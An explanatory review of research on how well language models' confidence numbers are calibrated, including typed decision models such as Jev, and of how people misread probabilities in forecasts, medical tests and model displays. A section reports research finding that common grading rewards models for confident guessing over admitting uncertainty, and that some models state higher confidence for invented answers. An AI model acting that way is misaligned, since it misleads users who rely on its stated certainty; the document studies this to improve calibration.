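The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this with a prompt that contains a question, the model's earlier answer, and ten phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The model generates its reply token by token, as it did the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that answers marked "90%" are right 90% of the time. When Li and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B for 960 probabilities, it used only eight different values, and 70% of its replies were either 0.95 or 0.05.

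To measure consistency, researchers ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it answers, and count how many answers agree in meaning. With the probabilities in the table, about 95 of 100 answers would name Mary Shelley. Counting by meaning solves the problem of wording, but a model that repeats the same myth every time is also perfectly consistent.

To produce trained confidence, developers collect questions with known answers and record how well the model does on each. They then fit a small component, often called a probe, that predicts how well the model will do from the values it computes while reading the question. Trained confidence is the only one of the four numbers that always comes from fitting to right and wrong answers. Like any predictive model, though, a probe may fail on questions unlike those in its training data.

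### How post-training affected calibration

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also asked models to judge their own proposed answers, and the probability of the reply "True" worked reasonably well as a measure of confidence. A component trained to predict whether a model would know an answer worked on familiar tasks but was poorly calibrated on new ones.

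OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that a model can lose much of its calibration in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. On part of a large multiple-choice exam, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. A likely reason is that pre-training rewards probabilities that match the true frequencies, while post-training often rewards answers that people prefer, whether or not the probabilities are right.

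Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that models strongly overstated their confidence and that token probabilities only partly explained this stated confidence. When prompted to reconsider, the models often gave second answers that were less accurate overall than their first.

### Why grading can teach models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces some confident errors to the way developers grade models. Most of the popular tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Developers who select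 and train models for high scores on such tests are in effect training them to guess.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and subtract t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, the same weight that net benefit gives to a false alarm. Answering then gains points on average only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

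In this account, errors also arise because some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of them wrong after pre-training. Better grading could teach the model to decline questions about these facts, but not to answer them correctly.

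The argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but not why they also state high confidence. The usual grading ignores stated confidence, so a model that guesses and adds "5% sure" neither loses nor gains points for doing so. Developers who want calibrated percentages therefore have to grade them too, for example with the Brier score.

### Can the numbers reveal a wrong answer?

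Recent studies disagree about how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models from different families the same 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, so right answers nearly always had higher confidence than wrong ones. Agreement with three further answers separated them less well, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. But the models made only nine and eight errors, too few to measure an AUROC precisely.

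Those errors still show that a model can be consistently wrong. One model repeated its mistake in all three further answers for four of its nine errors, and the other did so for two of its eight. Stated confidence also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning, the stated confidence in the same answers changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

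*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for four families of open models. The models' stated confidence was moderate for correct answers to factual questions and high for invented ones. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so when a correct answer was compared with an invented one, the invented one usually had the higher stated confidence. The models and questions differed from those in the trivia test, so both findings can be right. But a user who doesn't know which finding applies has little reason to rely on a stated percentage.

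### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Training a probe on questions with known answers might help, because it can learn which confident answers tend to be wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this on ten fairly small open models, using multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They tested the probe on whole topics left out of its training. For each question, it predicted the model's accuracy, defined as the probability the model assigned to the correct option.

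The researchers compared this trained confidence with the model's consistency, which they calculated directly from its probabilities for the M options:

consistency = 1 − entropy / log M

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

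Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 on the test topics. Part of the gain may come from the change of method, since confidence was a written percentage before training and the output of a probe afterward.

Whether the trained confidence tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the topic. On arithmetic test questions, which closely resembled the training questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On unfamiliar medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was far too confident on many medical questions that it almost always got wrong. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing.

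Yax and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on arithmetic. The models' confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on questions about science and medicine. The pattern also held for individual questions, as confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy more closely the less a question resembled those in the training data.

Yax and colleagues explain this by the information available to the model. For any question, the model has a signal of how concentrated its own answers are, but it can learn where it makes mistakes only from examples. A falsehood that appeared often in the training text can produce the same internal signal as a fact. An ensemble has the same problem when its members agree because they all lack the same information.

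Consistency is still useful for finding questions on which a model's answers vary, as the correlation of 0.81 on medical topics shows. It doesn't help find errors that the model makes every time. The experiment covered only models that answer without writing out any reasoning, so larger models that reason first might do better.

### Jev and other typed decision models

Typed decision models are a good test of whether developers can do better, because their developers sell the probability itself. The user supplies some text, a question and a list of possible answers. The model returns a probability for each listed answer instead of writing text, so the probability doesn't depend on how the model would phrase its answer.

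The best-known example is Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows Jev's answers to questions about a message from a customer whose payouts kept failing. It gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle the message, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.07 that the customer was asking for a refund.

*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) claims that Jev matches existing language models on quick decisions and is about 100 times as fast and efficient. Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions". According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the goal is for answers with a probability of 80% to be right about 80% of the time. TypeSafe hasn't published the training data or the model's design. Almeida also writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is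 true in the sense that Jev can't return an answer outside its list of possible answers, but it can still give a high probability to a wrong one.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on 37 public datasets with 346,009 requests. Jev's probabilities behaved differently for different kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Average probability | Observed frequency | ECE |
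|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question | 0.465 for "yes" | 0.518 | 0.052 |
| Many yes-or-no questions about one text | 0.209 for "yes" | 0.041 | 0.168 |

Jev's probabilities were far too high when a request included many labels at once, such as 28 emotions that a comment might express. Jev estimates the probability of each label separately, so its estimates don't reflect that usually only one or two emotions apply.

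For choices among several options, the median ECE was only 0.028 across 22 datasets, but the ECE tended to be largest where accuracy was lowest. It reached 0.279 on a dataset of emotions with unreliable labels, where Jev chose the right emotion 58.5% of the time. On easy tasks, a model can have a low ECE even if its probabilities can't help anyone find its mistakes. For example, a model that is right 98% of the time and always gives a probability of 1 has an ECE of 0.02.

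Jev's probabilities helped to find mistakes. When Deußer and colleagues kept only the most confident half of its answers, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on banking messages and from 58.5% to 73.3% on emotions. But Jev may have had an advantage on older tests. Unlike two open models, it did better on the questions in one well-known exam that need calculation than on the rest. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that its training data included such questions.

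### Do ordinary language models do as well?

Researchers posted 28 papers on typed decision models within nine days of Jev's release. Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed them in *Typed Decision Models* and found no sign that the new format makes answers more accurate than reading the probabilities of the same options from an ordinary language model. Most of the papers couldn't have detected such an advantage, because 21 of the 27 that evaluated a model didn't make this comparison. The five that clearly did gave no support for an advantage in accuracy. Jev's clearest advantages were speed and cost.

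Two later studies made the comparison directly. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) labelled the options with letters and read the probability of each letter from Gemma 4 31B, an open model. With temperature scaling but no further training, the model scored 79.6 on their own test of 2,352 questions, compared with 80.1 for Jev. The score averages a measure of accuracy and a measure of calibration. Training the model on 261,561 questions raised its score to 89.0, but the gain may be inflated because some of those questions came from the same program that generated part of the test.

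Some smaller models are less well calibrated. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) tested two untrained models on 231 public questions designed for decision models. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 81.4% correctly and had an ECE of 0.057, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model answered 56.7% correctly and had an ECE of 0.278. On the datasets used by Deußer and colleagues, the open model Qwen3.8-27B had almost the same average ECE as Jev (0.075 against 0.074), while the smaller Gemma-4-E4B had an ECE of 0.184.

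So good calibration doesn't require a special kind of model, and further training doesn't always damage it the way it did in GPT-4. Li and Wagle found that training on customer requests raised the larger model's ECE by 0.077 but lowered the smaller one's by 0.074. The effect can also depend on the task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compared the decision model Nimble-9B with the ordinary model its developers started from. The training lowered ECE by 4.2 percentage points on requests to a home assistant and raised it by 9.6 points on financial sentiment.

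### Do the probabilities fit together?

Calibration compares probabilities with outcomes, but probabilities should also be consistent with one another. If a model gives 0.7 to "the label is neutral", it should give 0.3 to "the label is not neutral". Li and colleagues tested this on 160 short texts, each of which had exactly one of three possible labels. For each text and label, they asked whether the label applied and, in a separate request, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities in each of the 480 pairs should add up to 1.

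| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs with the same answer to both questions |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated confidence | 0.122 | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 200 |

Jev did best, though its errors were about five times as large as random variation between its replies would produce. The two rows for Qwen show that it erred in opposite directions on the same questions, depending on which kind of confidence the researchers used. Its token probabilities for a statement and its opposite added up to less than 1 on average, and in 196 pairs they favored "no" for both. Its stated probabilities added up to slightly more than 1.

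When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Exactly one label applies, so the probabilities should average one third, but Jev's averaged 0.38. This calibration error can be detected without any labelled data. A sum of 1 wouldn't prove calibration, because a model could always give a probability of 1 to a wrong label and 0 to the other two.

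When a single question offers all three labels, Jev's probabilities add up to 1 by design. These probabilities differed by 0.09 on average from the ones Jev gave for the same labels in yes-or-no questions. A company that switches from one kind of question to the other should therefore choose a new threshold.

### Calibration on one task does not carry over to another

Iqbal and colleagues also measured how much Jev's calibration varies between tasks. For comparison, they trained DeBERTa, a much older type of language model, on thousands of labelled examples for each task. F1 in the table measures how well Jev classified the texts, averaged over the classes.

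| Task | Jev's F1 | Jev's ECE | Trained classifier's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a digital assistant | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Types of question | 0.922 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| Requests to a home assistant | 0.908 | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.752 | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| Hate speech | 0.514 | 0.279 | 0.141 |

On hate speech, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 45.5% of the texts, but only 67.4% of those answers were right. The trained classifier was also overconfident, with 84.2% of its answers at that confidence level right. Some of the difficulty may come from the task, since people often disagree about what counts as hate speech.

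The researchers then resampled the test data to change how common each class was. On financial sentiment, moderate changes raised Jev's ECE by 1.7 percentage points more than the trained classifier's. Averaged over 2,000 simulated changes, the difference was at most one point on every task. These effects are small compared with Jev's existing errors on the harder tasks. However, the simulations changed only the class frequencies, and in real use the texts may change too.

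Correcting for the new frequencies without labels helped a little. Expectation-maximization, which estimates them from the model's own predictions, lowered Jev's average ECE on hate speech under these changes from 0.271 to 0.254. Adding recalibration on labelled examples lowered it to 0.071. Labels helped more because most of the error existed before the frequencies changed. On financial sentences, for example, Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of 41.0%, although 59.5% of the sentences were neutral.

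### What a user may infer from "90% sure"

Users can infer very little from a confidence number unless they have tested it on their own task. A percentage that a chatbot wrote may help to rank answers to similar questions, but in some tests it ranked them backwards. A number that measures consistency means that the model would probably give the same answer again. A trained confidence score is more informative on questions close to its training data, but users usually don't know what those data were.

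A developer's claim that a model is calibrated may not hold for every user's data. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) gives the example of two companies that define spam in the same way but receive different mixes of email. Jev gives the same message the same probability at both companies, so it may be calibrated for one and not for the other. If 0.7 is the right probability for a message where half the email is spam, the prior-shift formula gives 0.21 where 10% is spam. The title overstates the problem, because Jev was well calibrated on many public datasets and each company can recalibrate it. The base rate also matters much less when the text makes the answer obvious.

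Such a test can be cheap. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) paid $0.094 to have Jev classify messages into 77 topics. Answers with a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 44% of the time. Temperature scaling with 50 labelled messages reduced the calibration error by a third.

Suppose a user labels a random sample of recent cases and finds that 90 of the 100 answers with confidence near 0.9 are right. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 83% to 94%. The user may expect roughly nine in ten such answers to be right on new cases of the same kind, as long as the model, prompt and options stay the same.

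Small changes to any of these can change the results. Deußer and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.138 for Jev on 970 financial sentences, while Iqbal and colleagues measured 0.095 on the same sentences with the same version. Different wording in the requests is the most likely reason, because repeating identical requests changed the ECE by at most 0.006. Tang and Zheng describe another experiment, in which swapping the option names "yes" and "no" while keeping the definitions in place lowered Jev's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.581.

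When users check only the uncertain answers, errors among the confident ones matter most because they will go unnoticed. Even if all 100 confident answers in a sample are right, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, or 300 unnoticed mistakes in every 10,000 confident answers.

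## How do people misread predicted probabilities, and what helps?

A well-calibrated probability can still mislead someone who misunderstands which event it refers to. People make this mistake even with weather forecasts, which many see every day.

### What "a 30% chance of rain" means to people

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities whether this forecast means that it will rain in 30% of the region tomorrow, for 30% of the time tomorrow, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists intend the last meaning, that at least a trace of rain falls the day after weather like today's in 3 out of 10 cases.

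About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this interpretation, but only a fifth to a third of the people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most common answer in all four European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time. That would make rain certain, but the forecast leaves a 70% chance of a dry day. Explaining the forecast in their own words, some people in New York and Berlin said it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

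Experience with forecasts giving a chance of rain helped only slightly. The Dutch had seen them since 1975, but people in Amsterdam still preferred the wrong answer. The explanation on the Dutch weather service's website may not have helped, because it described chances of 30% to 70% as rain "in some places".

The share of people who misread a forecast also depends on how researchers ask. In a 1980 study of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, the answer options were longer and more precise, and only 3% took the chance of rain to mean the share of the time it would rain and 3% the share of the area. More of them confused rain at one point with rain somewhere in the forecast area. But the psychologist Susan Joslyn says in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) that many people read the percentage as a share of the area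 or the time.

The mistake hardly affects when people take an umbrella. On average, people who understood the forecast would take one on an hour's errand at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area. Such mistakes can matter more in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. When the psychiatrist instead said that three to five out of every 10 patients had such problems, patients seemed less anxious.

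The researchers recommend always stating the reference class. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain could add that it rains after 3 out of 10 such forecasts, and that the percentage does not refer to how long, where or how much it rains. This is sensible advice, but their survey didn't test whether the added explanation helps people understand the forecast.

### Ignoring the base rate

Another common mistake is overlooking how rare an event is. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports on a study in which researchers asked 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students about a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. Only 14 knew that a person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. The chance is that low because there are about 50 false alarms for each real case.

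Morgan, Pineles and colleagues put almost the same question to 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 2021). The median answer was 95%, the test's specificity. The researchers also described four patients and asked for the probability of disease before and after a test. The table compares the median estimates with the ranges an expert panel took from published evidence.

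| Condition | Estimate before the test | Evidence | Estimate after a positive test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

Much of the error was in the practitioners' estimates before the test. The researchers used each person's estimates before and after the result to calculate the likelihood ratio that the person had implicitly used. For a positive urine culture, the median ratio was 9, which matches the evidence, so the typical practitioner updated correctly from an initial estimate that was far too high. For a positive exercise test of the heart, the median was 21, although the evidence supports a ratio of less than 3. For a negative mammogram, the median was 1, so the result didn't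 change the typical estimate.

*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* surveyed 414 family physicians in Istanbul. Their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before any test was 10%, compared with 0.2% in the evidence. About half of the physicians were still in residency, but fully trained doctors gave similar estimates. These estimates may lead to needless treatment. For the patient with a positive urine culture but no urinary symptoms, 71% of the physicians would prescribe antibiotics.

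A calibrated model could spare doctors this calculation, but a doctor who thinks 5% of such women have breast cancer may not believe a model that gives 0.3%.

### Counts instead of percentages

The best-studied remedy is to replace percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single group of people. Here is the earlier example of false alarms in both forms:

- **Percentages:** 1% of people have a disease. A test flags 90% of the people who have it and 10% of the people who don't.
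- **Natural frequencies:** Of 1,000 people, 10 have a disease, and a test flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 people who don't have it.

With the counts, a reader only has to add 9 and 99 to see that 9 of the 108 flagged people, or 8.3%, have the disease. This works only if the counts all come from the same 1,000 people. "90 of every 100 people with the disease" is also a count, but it leaves out how rare the disease is.

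*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers and found that natural frequencies, which are counts rather than percentages, helped on average. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that, in that analysis, natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 24%. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports that visual aids such as tree diagrams raised the share from 4% to 26% for probabilities and from 24% to 47% for natural frequencies. Probabilities with a diagram therefore worked about as well as natural frequencies without one.

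Individual studies often find higher success rates. The table shows results from *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, which tested medical students; *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*; and *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*.

| Task | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
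|---|---|---|
| Medical students, four problems | 7% | 45% |
| Managers, four problems | 20% | 39% |
| Tree study, text only | 6% | 42% |
| Tree study, tree diagram only | 22% | 60% |

Many people still get the answer wrong when given counts. Weber and colleagues found that many participants had turned the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck, perhaps because school had taught them to calculate that way. The review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* describes the results for diagrams as mixed. People who are good with numbers do better with both counts and probabilities.

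Researchers have argued for more than two decades about why counts help. One group, led by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, thinks the human mind evolved to handle counts because people encountered events one at a time. The other group thinks counts help only because they show how one set of people fits inside another, such as the 9 correctly flagged people among all 108 flagged. On this "nested sets" account, any format that makes these relations clear should help.

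Some evidence favors the nested-sets account. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment that used diagrams to train students, some with chances and others with frequencies. Both groups improved to between 64% and 74% correct, with no sign of a difference between them. In another study, advanced medical students who saw all the relevant numbers in a diagram solved 73% of problems stated in probabilities and 80% of those stated in natural frequencies. But supporters of the evolutionary account reply that their theory always included the clearer relations between sets, and that these results therefore don't refute it.

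Neither theory explains everything. Fenwick and colleagues point out that people can also learn to use Bayes' theorem directly, though they tend to forget it sooner than they forget how to work with counts. In one study, people trained in the formula got about 60% of answers right just after training but only about 20% five weeks later, while people trained to draw up counts kept their high accuracy. When researchers paid the formula group for correct answers, its accuracy stayed at about 70%, partly because some people practiced. The dispute matters little for designing a display, because a diagram of counts should help under either theory.

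### What users think a language model knows

Language models usually answer without stating a probability, so users have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well users do this. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answer, usually followed by its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, taken from token probabilities that participants couldn't see.

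| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

When people saw the models' usual explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

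Some of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers selected them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the two models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Someone used to more accurate answers could reasonably expect higher accuracy here. But the selection doesn't explain the gap in AUROC, since the models' own confidence separated right from wrong answers much better on the same questions.

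In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. People trusted long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, more than short ones, and they trusted a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" least. Yet the extra text didn't help them spot errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

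People did respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". The researchers simulated a model that words its answers according to its confidence by keeping only the estimates people made when the wording happened to match that confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

This did not make people's own answers more accurate. Most participants didn't know the subjects well enough to improve on a doubtful answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. "I am not sure" is therefore most useful to people who can look up the answer or ask an expert. The models in this study are old, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

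### Does calibration change what people do?

Users may also fail to notice when a model's numbers improve. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 people 20 rain forecasts, each giving only a probability. For each forecast, participants imagined planning an outdoor activity and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel it. They then learned whether it had rained and rated their trust in the model. Another 175 people decided whether to approve loans, first from the borrower's details and then with a predicted probability of repayment. They earned or lost a few cents depending on whether the borrower repaid.

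Different groups saw a neural network's original probabilities, the same probabilities recalibrated with isotonic regression, or versions with a psychological adjustment. Recalibration did not increase the probabilities' influence on decisions. People's ratings correlated with the predictions about as strongly as they did for the original model, and people's trust was about the same. However, the original model was already fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans. People choosing on a five-point scale could easily miss differences of that size.

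The adjustment comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A stated probability p has the same effect on a decision as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is a number estimated from experiments. With the study's value of 0.71, a stated 90% has the effect of about 79%, and a stated 10% has the effect of about 17%. Nizri and colleagues tried to cancel this out by displaying more extreme numbers. Their approximate formula turns a calibrated 80% into about 94%, where an exact inverse would give 91%, and a calibrated 20% into about 13%.

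In both tasks, people's ratings correlated more strongly with these adjusted predictions than with the ones that were only recalibrated, although their reported trust didn't change. The stronger correlation may arise because the adjusted predictions were spread over a wider range, which tends to raise correlations. The correlation was lower in a control group that saw similar numbers with randomly chosen outcomes, which suggests that people noticed whether the forecasts came true. The wider spread could still have had some effect.

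The study measured how closely people followed the predictions, not whether they made better decisions. The adjusted numbers are also no longer calibrated, so someone who compares them with a decision threshold, or adds them up to estimate a total, will get the wrong answer. This is a good reason not to display them as probabilities, at least until a study shows that they improve decisions.

### Five ways to describe a model's performance

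Another option is to tell users how often the model is right. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to decide whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, based on details such as age, education and working hours. One group had no help. The other groups saw the answers of a model that was right in 80% of the cases, along with information about its reliability that differed between groups.

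| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% |
| The model's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after learning that the model is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The answer and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the overall accuracy and the accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without a model, and they made fewer than two extra correct decisions in 40. The model's overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't help people decide which answers to reject. The researchers calculated the accuracy for similar people by training a decision tree to sort cases by where the model tended to go wrong. They then displayed the model's share of correct answers in the group of cases each one belonged to.

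Both kinds of number also misled people when they were high but the model's answer was wrong. The model made eight errors, and the researchers had chosen the cases so that four came with a high number and four with a low one. Compared with seeing the answer alone, a low number roughly halved the odds that people followed the wrong answer. A high number multiplied those odds by 1.9 when it showed the accuracy for similar people and by 2.8 when it showed the model's confidence. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

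In the original data, when the model was wrong but confident, people who saw its accuracy for similar people followed the wrong answer more often than people who saw only the answer. This doesn't support the claim in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article that applies these results to medicine, that accuracy on similar cases is especially valuable in that situation. Doctors might also respond differently, because they know more about their patients than the participants knew about strangers' incomes.

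### Designing a display

A hospital could combine these findings in a short note beside each flag. For the earlier example of a model that raises 1,080 flags, the note might read: "At this hospital, 90 of the last 1,080 patients flagged by this model had the disease (8%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 10%)." A diagram could show the 90 patients among the 1,080.

Some parts of this note have stronger evidence than others. Many experiments support using counts, but in nearly all of them people had to calculate the answer themselves. They don't show that "90 of 1,080" is clearer than "8%" when the calculation is already done, as it is in the note. Naming the patients and the event addresses the mistakes people made about rain, though that survey didn't test a remedy. Reporting results for similar cases helped in the income experiment, but so did a plain confidence score. None of the experiments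 on language models, forecasts or incomes tested an interval around a probability, so the range of 7% to 10% might inform some readers and confuse others.

The hospital should therefore test the note on its own staff. It can ask them to explain the number in their own words, which would reveal mistakes like those about rain. It can also compare their decisions with and without the note, including on cases where the model is confidently wrong. Asking staff whether they trust the model is less informative, because in the rain and loan experiments people's decisions changed while their reported trust stayed the same.
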